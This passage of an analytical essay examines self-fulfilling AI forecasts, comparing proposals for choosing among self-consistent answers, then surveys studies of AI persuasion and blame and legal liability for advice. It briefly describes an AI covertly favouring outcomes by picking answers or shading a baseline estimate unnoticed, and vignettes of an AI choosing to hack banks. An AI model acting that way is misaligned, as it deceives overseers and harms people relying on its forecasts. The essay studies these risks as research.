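If designers don't choose which self-consistent answer the AI should report, the training method will determine it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two possible outcomes, a proper scoring rule favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer, and this includes the rules they designed to keep the error small. In the founder's case, 0.1 and 0.9 happen to tie under the Brier score, each with an expected loss of 0.09, while 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16. If the pessimistic answer were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected loss would be about 0.05, and the score would favour the answer that makes the startup likely to fail.

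When an AI is repeatedly retrained on recent outcomes, the answer it settles on depends on accidents such as its starting forecast, not on which answer would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, because the AI isn't choosing an answer to serve a goal. But it is an odd way to decide someone's future, since a difference of 0.02 in the first forecast can determine whether a startup will probably succeed or probably fail.

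*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) offers a less arbitrary possibility. Outcomes often depend partly on factors the model cannot affect, which the paper calls stable signals. For the founder, one might be the quality of her product. The paper proves that suitably adjusted retraining moves towards such a signal even when it is weak compared with the model's influence. One of the adjustments is regularisation, which penalises large parameter values. Oesterheld and colleagues object to regularising a scoring rule because the rule would no longer be proper, so it would stop rewarding honesty even about events the forecast can't affect.

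*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find, so it studies mixtures of several models. In the founder's case, a designer could similarly have the AI report 0.1 or 0.9 at random. Either answer would be correct and the AI would not choose between them, but few founders would want their prospects decided by chance.

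### Criteria that people can audit

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold and its audited criteria. They would accept measures of calibration on past data, of how far an answer is from being self-consistent, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Of these, only the estimates of harm could help choose between 0.1 and 0.9, because the Predictor's past calibration is the same whichever answer the Scaffold releases, and both answers are exactly self-consistent.

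The founder's prospects depend on how someone defines the harm. If the harm is the startup's failure, the Scaffold releases the forecast of 0.9. Suppose instead that the harm is investors losing more than $5 million, and that only the optimistic forecast attracts that much money. The harm then has a probability of 0.1 after a forecast of 0.9 and 0 after a forecast of 0.1, so the Scaffold releases 0.1.

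Bengio and colleagues say that people should define the harm, because defining it is a very difficult normative decision. They add that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their own definition is under less optimisation pressure, because the Scaffold uses it but training does not.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the adviser report a set of probabilities instead of picking one. The set needs a stricter test of correctness than whether it contains the probability that results from announcing it. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes that weaker test. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 also pass, which would leave the adviser with the same choice as before. The weaker test also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" might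 settle on 0.2 and act on that.

Let f(C) be the probability of success after the adviser announces the set C. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ is any subset of C that readers might adopt as though it were the whole answer. C must contain the probability that results from adopting each subset, and no others. One subset is the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer. It results in the baseline, the chance of success with no forecast, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline.

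A smallest set of this kind always exists. We can call a set safe if acting on any part of it leads to a probability inside it. The range from 0 to 1 is safe, so there is at least one safe set. The probabilities that belong to every safe set also form a safe set, because any part of that set is part of every safe set, and acting on it therefore leads to a probability in all of them. This is the smallest safe set. Each probability in it results from acting on some part of it, because removing a probability that no part produced would leave an even smaller safe set.

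Heitzig derives this from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about ordered collections. The derivation does not require a continuous reaction function, unlike the proof that a single correct forecast exists. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The guarantee can be of little practical use. In the Covid example, where no single forecast could be correct, the smallest set contains 0 and 1. The policy makers would learn only that many infections are either certain or impossible, depending on what they do.

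### When the answer is an interval

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers adviser reports that must be intervals. The adviser gives the smallest interval that exactly spans the results of adopting its parts, including the baseline. His theorem identifies this interval under two conditions:

- The reaction function for single forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises.
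- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the span of those that its individual members would produce. Heitzig calls this "no overshoot".

The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

For the firm, the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p rises steadily with p, and the second condition holds if lenders who read a range act on some number within it. The baseline is 0.5, and repeatedly correcting the forecast brings it to 0.4, so the adviser reports "0.4 to 0.5".

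The upper half of that interval applies only if the lenders disregard it. If they act on any number from 0.4 to 0.5, the firm's chance of survival is between 0.4 and 0.45. There was also only one self-consistent answer for this firm, so the adviser had no choice for the interval to remove, and the interval gives the lenders less information than a forecast of 0.4 would.

The first condition excludes self-defeating forecasts, such as a navigation service's prediction of light traffic. These forecasts still have a smallest interval, but it does not necessarily run from the baseline to an equilibrium.

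### The founder's two sets

To apply his method to the startup, Heitzig has to assume how the founder responds to a range. In his model, uncertainty unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards the baseline of 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.24w,

where m is the midpoint of the announced range, w is its width, and g is the reaction function for single forecasts. He starts with no answer and adds its result, then repeatedly adds the results of every part of the set so far.

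The smallest set has gaps. It contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, then only isolated points, such as 0.27 and 0.31, up to the baseline of 0.40. The gaps remain when he repeats the calculation on a finer grid. They arise because the model breaks the no-overshoot condition. The pull towards 0.4 can move the result of a narrow range outside the span of its members' results. The set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline lies below the unstable answer of 0.8, so the calculation drifts down towards 0.1 and never reaches the optimistic answers.

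Heitzig therefore offers an alternative, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. For the founder, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

His formula also gives the startup's chance of success after each possible report:

| Report | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Smallest set, 0.10 to 0.40 with gaps | 0.22 |
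| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Wider set, 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

### Who made the choice?

Each set comes from a rule that leaves the AI no choice, yet the founder is nearly twice as likely to succeed under one rule as under the other. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between them is "a real modelling decision". The smallest set treats success and failure alike, since swapping their labels would not change the method, but it favours self-consistent answers within reach of the baseline. A startup that investors would have neglected anyway therefore gets a pessimistic report, which makes its prospects worse.

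So the designer did make a choice, but not the kind Heitzig wants to take away from the AI. The designer chooses the rule once, before anyone asks about this founder, and other people can inspect it. An AI that picked an answer for each question could favour one outcome thousands of times without anyone noticing the pattern.

The AI may still have some discretion through the estimates that go into the rule. If the interval theorem applied to the founder, the adviser would report 0.1 to 0.79 with a baseline of 0.79, but 0.81 to 0.9 with a baseline of 0.81. An AI that could shade its baseline estimate by 0.02 could in effect choose which interval to report. Heitzig proposes training the estimates for accuracy alone, with no training signal passing back through the selection of the report. His rule therefore depends on something like consequence-invariant training and can't replace it.

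### Will readers use a range as intended?

Strong self-consistency lets readers adopt any part of the answer but assumes they all adopt the same part. One investor may prepare for 0.1 while another bets on 0.9, and f(C′) doesn't describe that mixture. If half the firm's lenders act on 0.4 and half on 0.5, its chance of survival is 0.425, which is still in the interval. But a mixture isn't guaranteed to give a result within the founder's answer.

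Readers may also respond to the width of a range. Investors might take "0.1 to 0.9" to mean that the adviser knows nothing about the startup, when the adviser may know a great deal and be giving a wide range because the outcome depends on their reaction. The adviser could explain this, but the explanation would be part of the answer and could change their reaction again.

A range can also leave the reader unable to decide. A lender who needs at least a 0.45 chance of repayment can't tell from "0.4 to 0.5" whether to renew the loan.

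### Estimating reactions to answers never given

All these methods require knowing what would happen after answers that the adviser does not release. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 single forecasts, 5,050 wider intervals and more than 10^30 possible sets of forecasts. Each time the adviser answers, it observes the result of only the answer it gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

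Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that in many situations it is hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to defeat or fulfil itself. He considers a teacher deciding whether to warn a student of failure. A warning may make the student work harder and so prove false, but a teacher whose warnings often prove false loses credibility.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, and adding the results to the training data. The Predictor could then learn how people tend to respond to forecasts. But results from a toy market may be little help in predicting whether these particular investors would lose their nerve at 0.79 or at 0.6.

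The methods require different amounts of knowledge about how people react. Under the interval theorem, the adviser needs to know only how people would react to single forecasts between the baseline and the nearby equilibrium, although checking the no-overshoot condition also takes some knowledge of how they respond to ranges. The Scaffold's choice of 0.9 as the less harmful answer requires knowing that an optimistic forecast far from the baseline would come true. If that were wrong and investors discounted the forecast to 0.75, repeated corrections would take the startup down to 0.1.

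### Is preferring the less harmful answer a form of agency?

If a Scaffold releases 0.9 because that answer makes failure less likely, it selects the answer for its effect. It would have no reason to prefer 0.9 if failure were just as unlikely after 0.1, so under Ward and colleagues' definition it intends to make failure less likely. Bengio and colleagues accept this, describing the guardrail as intentionally sensitive to consequences and saying that the whole system may be an agent even when the Predictor is not. They aim to confine the agency to code that people can read.

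Rubi and Johannes see a drawback in this, which is that an oracle that picks the "better" prediction for humanity needs a correct account of what is better, and avoiding that problem was one reason to build an oracle. The Scaffold's power is narrower than an ordinary agent's, since it can choose only among answers that would come true. That power could still be considerable, because forecasts about banks and share prices may have very different self-consistent answers.

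Ignoring the difference between the answers is hard to defend when one of them would plainly cause harm. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the adviser announces 0.05, and with probability 0.95 if it announces 0.95. An adviser that knows this and announces 0.95 starts a run that an equally accurate answer would have avoided. The doctrine of double effect would not excuse this choice, because the harmful answer has no benefit that the other lacks. Heitzig's smallest set might not help either, because if the bank's baseline were already on the side that leads to a run, the set would stretch from there towards 0.95.

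The case for an audited preference weakens when people disagree about what counts as harm. If two startups compete for the same investors, a forecast of 0.9 for one may mean 0.1 for the other, and a criterion based on harm would have to favour one founder over the other. The adviser could instead give the investors conditional forecasts for both startups and let them decide which to fund.

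## How far do AI answers change what people do, and whom do people blame?

The running example used an assumed value for how strongly lenders react to a forecast. Researchers have measured how people react to real AI systems, though mostly to advice and persuasive conversation rather than to single numbers. Psychologists have also studied whom people hold responsible when a person and an AI both contribute to a harm.

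### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a treatment, and they usually judge a model by how well it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can predict well and still harm patients.

In their example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, using records from when every patient had radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the formal version, van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that radiotherapy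 does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

Some invented numbers show why the model still looks good:

| Patients | Model's forecast of survival | Survivors when all had treatment | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |

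The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because all the extra deaths occur in the group that the model already ranked lower.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model forecasts 0.4 for patients who now survive with probability 0.2. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes, so a helpful model fails the same check. If doctors start giving preventive drugs to people with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the forecasts turn out too high. The AUC can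 also fall, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Retraining wouldn't help the cancer patients either. Suppose the centre treats anyone with a forecast above 0.5. A retrained model would forecast 0.2 for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would withhold treatment, and their survival rate would be 0.2. No other forecast would come true for these patients, since any forecast above 0.5 would lead to treatment and a survival rate of 0.4.

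Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that make a kind of conditional forecast by predicting what would happen under each treatment. They also recommend trials that give the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compare how their patients fare with how other caregivers' patients do. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations with two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. It shows that routine checks can miss this kind of harm, but not how often they do.

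Related worries arise elsewhere in medicine. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that when doctors withdraw treatment as futile, the patient's death seems to prove them right, and an AI may then learn from that death. The paper suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model that excludes a group from life support could also hide the fact that later improvements in the equipment would have helped them.

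In the radiotherapy example, the centre's own rule turns the forecast into a decision, so no one needs persuading. Without such a rule, the forecast's effect depends on how people respond to it.

### Believing that an AI has predicted one's choice

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held three dollars only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid one dollar more than taking only Box B.

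In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people who were told about an AI prediction gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 of 100 who were told that a random wheel had decided the contents. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 601 people, where 42–45% of people in the AI groups and 15% in the random groups gave up the dollar. Across both experiments, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

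No AI made a prediction, and participants learned the supposed prediction only after they had chosen. The experiments therefore measure the effect of believing that one is predictable, not of reading a forecast. The lenders, by contrast, read a number about someone else's prospects.

Belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the result. In the second experiment, participants in the AI groups thought, on average, that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. Suppose someone treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability a whichever choice they make. Taking only Box B is then worth 3a dollars on average, and taking both is worth 4 − 3a, so giving up the dollar pays more on average only if a is above two thirds. People who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept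 it. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also like to act in line with what they expect themselves to do.

Predictions by human experts also have this effect. Another 303 people read stories with a similar structure, such as one about an employer who predicts whether a candidate will interview elsewhere. They gave up the sure benefit in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did and 11% when nobody did.

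In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. For half of them, the program always predicted that they would take both boxes. The program learned nothing between rounds, but its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% because more people began taking both. Naito and Shirado describe this as self-fulfilling. Part of the rise has a simpler explanation, since someone who keeps finding Box B empty has good reason to take the dollar in Box A. Even so, 31% still left the dollar behind in the final round, about twice the rate in the earlier random groups.

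### Advice about real decisions

The best evidence on everyday advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The trial recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

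Neither figure is the share of people whose decision the AI changed. Someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one. The control group received advice about hobbies, so the 16-point gap compares people's willingness to follow two kinds of advice. A group that had the same problems but discussed them with nobody would have better shown what people would have done anyway.

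The trial gives clearer evidence about personalisation because the researchers randomly decided which conversations would draw on the participant's personal details. Access to those details raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the uncertainty range for the increase only just excluded zero. Even when an automated grader rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of those who received it said they had followed it. But participants who had discussed a personal problem had no lasting gain in well-being over those who had talked about hobbies.

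In *Tailored to you*, a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information. Repeated contact affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did, but personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The trial mainly recorded attitudes and what people disclosed, so it is better evidence of their willingness to rely on an AI than of what they later did.

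People don't accept all advice, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad.

### Persuasion by argument

In other trials, researchers told AI systems to persuade people and directly measured what those people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants had a short conversation with an AI about one of eight real petitions, or about something non-political. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

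Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Many of the extra signers therefore had a motive before the conversation. Under the narrow reading of Moore's condition about motive, the AI gave them no new motive, although it was still a factual cause of their signing.

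In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a control conversation. A conversation with a professional canvasser, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new chance to donate and found no detectable effect from either conversation. In the related experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

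The experiments on opinions also suggest that the AI's advantage comes from writing longer replies faster. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

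These results are a poor guide to the effect of a bare forecast, because an AI adviser that announces only a probability makes one claim and offers no argument for it. The running example assumes that announcing 0.4 raises the share of lenders who withdraw by 20 percentage points. That is about the effect a seven-minute persuasive conversation had on petition signing, which takes almost no effort. Professional lenders with money at stake might respond less, or they might respond more because they have paid for the forecast. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see different numbers before they decided, which is the direct way to estimate a reaction function.

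The trials also cannot show whether an AI would choose an answer for its effect without being told to, because the researchers set the goal of persuasion themselves. An honest adviser could have just as much influence, so detecting a motive would require something closer to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test.

### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to read stories in which hacking leads to large losses at a bank and to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses. In the first study, a user asks an AI to make money quickly and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42.

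The second study recruited 159 people and varied who made which decision:

| Version of the story | User's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, and AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. When the user ordered the hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. The ratings reversed when the AI chose the criminal method, but letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how much people saw it as a cause.

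Carro and Lagnado attribute the result to how much freedom the AI seems to have. They compare it with an earlier experiment in which one person told another to do something harmful, and participants generally named the person who did it as the cause. A person can refuse such an order, while an AI that obeys one may look more like a tool. This fits Hart and Honoré's observation that people trace harm back to a free and deliberate act. But the user's intentions and rule-breaking also varied. A user who asks only for money has broken no rule and intends no harm, and either fact could lower their rating. When participants in the first study explained their answers, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned broken rules.

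### The same act by a person and by an AI

For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Combining these ratings with those from the second study shows how people judged a human and an AI who did the same thing:

| Part played in the story | Rating if human | Rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to make money by hacking | 82 | 56 |
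| Carries out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 51 | 27 |
| Chooses to hack, and does it | 93 | 80 |

The human got the higher rating every time. The ratings in the two columns come from people recruited for separate studies, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person obeyed, the estimates for the AI and the person did not differ significantly. People thus saw the AI's order as about as necessary to the losses as the human's act, yet rated the human as much more of a cause. Judges make a similar distinction when they accept that an adviser was a factual cause but don't hold the adviser legally responsible because someone else later chose to act.

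### Adding the developer, or dividing the AI

A fourth study, which also recruited 160 people, added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and a user then ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and then left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer as causing the losses about as much as the user did in the first version, and about as much as the AI did in the second, even though the developer was further from the losses than the AI.

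Including the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the ratings for the AI. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the worry that nobody will be held responsible for what autonomous systems do, known as a "responsibility gap". But the developer behaved badly in both stories, so the study doesn't show how people would judge one that had tested its product carefully.

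The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. This resembles an AI adviser whose answers go to a lending program instead of a person. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 as a cause and the language model 69. The user scored 25, half the user's score when the story described a single AI. A company could therefore make its customers seem less responsible just by describing its product as several parts.

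### AI that only advises

The AI that gives orders in the role-swapped stories is the closest to an AI adviser, because it can affect the bank only through what a person does. When it proposed the crime, people still rated it 56 as a cause and 57 for blame. When it suggested only making money and the person thought of hacking, those ratings fell to 27 and 26. An adviser that recommends a harmful act may therefore attract considerable blame even though someone else freely carries it out.

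Other research summarised by Carro and Lagnado has mixed findings on whether people blame humans or machines more. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people held AI systems more accountable in a study of algorithmic recommendations, and Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found something similar for everyday tasks that people and AI do together. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people judged human and AI agents about equally in a health setting. Joo (2024) found that people who see an AI as having a mind blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

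All studies that use such stories measure people's intuitions, which may influence jurors and public debate but don't determine the law. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies received no legal directions like those at issue in *Field*. The stories also stated as fact what the AI had decided and why, which would be among the hardest things to prove in a real dispute.

An order to rob a bank is also very different from a forecast. When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned bad intentions and broken rules. The firm's case has neither if the adviser is honest, so the hacking stories give little indication of whether people would blame the adviser, the lenders or nobody.

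## Who is liable when someone acts on an AI's answer?

Courts have long had rules for who is liable when someone relies on a bad reference, a wrong valuation or a faulty map. They are now working out which of those rules fit an AI's answers. Under most of them, liability depends more on what the adviser undertook to do, who could reasonably rely on the advice, and whether the adviser took enough care than on what the adviser intended.

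### Careless statements

Judges have long hesitated to award damages for careless statements that cause only financial loss, because a statement can reach people the speaker never had in mind. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), resembles the running example. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bank replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. The agency relied on this and lost about £17,000 when Easipower collapsed. The House of Lords held that people who give information or advice can owe a duty of care if they take responsibility for the answer and should know that someone will reasonably rely on it. The agency still lost the case, because the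 bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

Disclaimers do not always prevent liability. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held a surveyor liable to the buyer of a modest house he had valued for a mortgage lender, because it thought it unreasonable for him to disclaim responsibility to her. An AI company whose terms tell consumers to check every answer would face a similar test of fairness in England.

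The duty also depends on why the adviser gave the answer. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who used its published accounts to plan a takeover, because the accounts existed to help shareholders supervise the managers. A company that sells lenders AI forecasts about a firm would probably owe a duty to those lenders, but not to a stranger who sees a forecast online and buys the firm's shares.

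Forecasts from a mathematical model get no special legal protection. In 2014 an Australian appeal court held the rating agency Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had bought complex notes with its top rating, which signals a very low risk of default. The notes lost more than 90% of their value. The agency had no contract with the councils, but it knew that investors like them would rely on the rating.

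### How far the duty reaches

Someone who relies on a careless answer may lose money for reasons that have little to do with the error. Lord Hoffmann gave an example in the *SAAMCO* case (1996). A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee, and the doctor carelessly says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled, and an avalanche injures him. The doctor's carelessness is a factual cause of the injury, but he isn't liable because the injury has nothing to do with the knee.

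*SAAMCO* concerned property valuations. Lord Hoffmann said that an adviser who supplies information for someone else's decision is liable only for the consequences of the information being wrong, while an adviser who advises on what to do is liable for all the foreseeable consequences of the course they recommend.

Suppose a firm asks to borrow £1,000,000 against its buildings, and the lender asks an adviser to value them first. The adviser carelessly reports £1,200,000. A careful adviser would have reported £900,000, and the lender would have refused the loan. The firm then fails without repaying anything. Property prices have fallen by then, and the buildings sell for £500,000.

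| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lender's loss (£1,000,000 − £500,000) | £500,000 |
| Amount by which the adviser overvalued the buildings | £300,000 |
| Damages if the adviser was asked only for a valuation | £300,000 |
| Damages if the adviser was asked whether to make the loan | £500,000 |

The valuer is not liable for £200,000 of the loss because the lender would have lost that much even if the valuation had been right. If the buildings had been worth £1,200,000, the same £400,000 fall would have reduced their value to £800,000. The £300,000 is the most the lender can recover from the valuer. If prices had held and the buildings had sold for £900,000, the lender would have lost £100,000 and recovered all of it.

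Many advisers do something between supplying a fact and recommending a decision. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), an auditor wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method that kept changes in the value of its interest-rate contracts out of its reported capital. The society bought more of these contracts. When the error came to light, its capital fell below the level its regulator required, and it had to close the contracts early, which cost about £32.7 million.

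The UK Supreme Court held the auditor liable for that loss, but halved the damages because the society had itself been imprudent. The majority said courts should ask what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against, rather than sort advisers into the two categories. The society had asked about the accounting method to find out whether it could afford the contracts, and a correct answer would have prevented the harm it suffered.

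On the same day, the court applied this approach in *Khan v Meadows*. A doctor carelessly led a woman to believe she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and an unrelated condition, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, so the costs of both conditions followed from the doctor's mistake. The court awarded her the £1.4 million for haemophilia, not the £9 million for both conditions, because she had consulted the doctor only about haemophilia.

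An AI adviser that gives separate forecasts for renewing and withdrawing leaves the decision to the lender, so under the older approach it would look like a mere supplier of information. Under the approach used since 2021, a court would ask why the lender wanted the forecasts. If the company behind the adviser sells them to help lenders decide whether to renew, a bad renewal is the risk it should have taken care to guard against.

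Damages are also harder to assess when the AI's error is in a probability. Suppose the AI carelessly reports a 0.9 chance that a firm will survive if its loan is renewed, when the true chance is 0.7, and a lender that requires at least 0.8 renews. If the firm fails, the lender can show that it would have withdrawn had the AI reported 0.7. But 30 of 100 such firms would fail at the true probability, and 10 would fail even if 0.9 were correct. By the logic of *SAAMCO*, the AI company might argue that it should pay only two thirds of the lender's loss. *SAAMCO* concerned a valuation that was simply wrong, so it doesn't settle whether damages for a mistaken probability should be reduced this way.

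### When the answer harms the person it is about

*Hedley Byrne* protects people who rely on an answer. In the running example, the lenders rely on the forecast but get their money back. The firm is harmed without having relied on the forecast, so it needs a different basis for a claim.

UK courts have sometimes allowed claims by the person whom a careless statement describes. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer who writes a reference owes a duty of care to the former employee it describes. In *Durkin v DSG Retail* (2014), the UK Supreme Court upheld £8,000 in damages against a lender that had carelessly told credit reference agencies that a customer was in default. A firm could argue by analogy that a company that forecasts the firm's survival for the firm's lenders owes the firm a duty too. The analogy isn't perfect, since Spring was a former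 employee and Durkin had signed a credit agreement with the lender, while the firm may have had no dealings with the forecaster.

Even if the company owed such a duty, the firm could complain only about a careless forecast. The self-consistent answer, 0.4, hurts the firm, but a careful forecaster would announce the same figure. Neither *Spring* nor *Durkin* requires someone to withhold a careful and accurate opinion because it will do damage.

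Suppose a founder's startup would succeed with probability 0.1 if an AI adviser forecast 0.1, and with probability 0.9 if it forecast 0.9. The law has no ready answer to whether the AI's company is liable for a forecast of 0.1. If the founder complains, the company can point out that the forecast was correct. She would have to argue that a careful adviser also considers what other correct forecasts it could have given.

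### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

A person hurt by bad information may try to sue over a defective product instead of a careless statement. This can be easier because many American states hold manufacturers strictly liable for at least some defects, so the injured person need not prove carelessness. But American courts have mostly refused to apply strict liability to books.

In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that strict product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that the threat of liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also held that the publisher, which had not written the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

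Courts had already reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts made by Jeppesen. In *Aetna v Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart gave correct figures, but its two drawings were the same size, though one covered 15 miles and the other three, so a pilot could easily assume they shared a scale. The court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v United States* (1985), the court held Jeppesen liable even though its chart accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure that the government had published.

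The *Winter* judges explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because the readers had used the book much as a pilot uses a chart, to make a dangerous decision that depended on technical details. The judges added that software might also count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

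A chatbot differs from both because it composes an answer for one person, often after learning about that person's situation, and the company that offers it built the system that wrote the answer. *Winter*'s reason for excusing a publisher that only printed someone else's work is therefore weaker for that company. But a chatbot also produces essays, jokes and opinions, and the worry about discouraging ideas applies to those.

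*The Phantom Agent*, an article by Gervais and Nay on AI and legal responsibility, describes courts as increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. It contrasts a chatbot sold to consumers with a risk-assessment tool that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. An American appeals court held in 2020 that the tool was not a product. An AI adviser that gives lenders a single probability looks more like that tool than like the chatbot.

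### Claims over chatbot answers

In the small claim *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline was liable even though the customer chose freely to buy the ticket, because its duty existed to protect people who relied on its answers.

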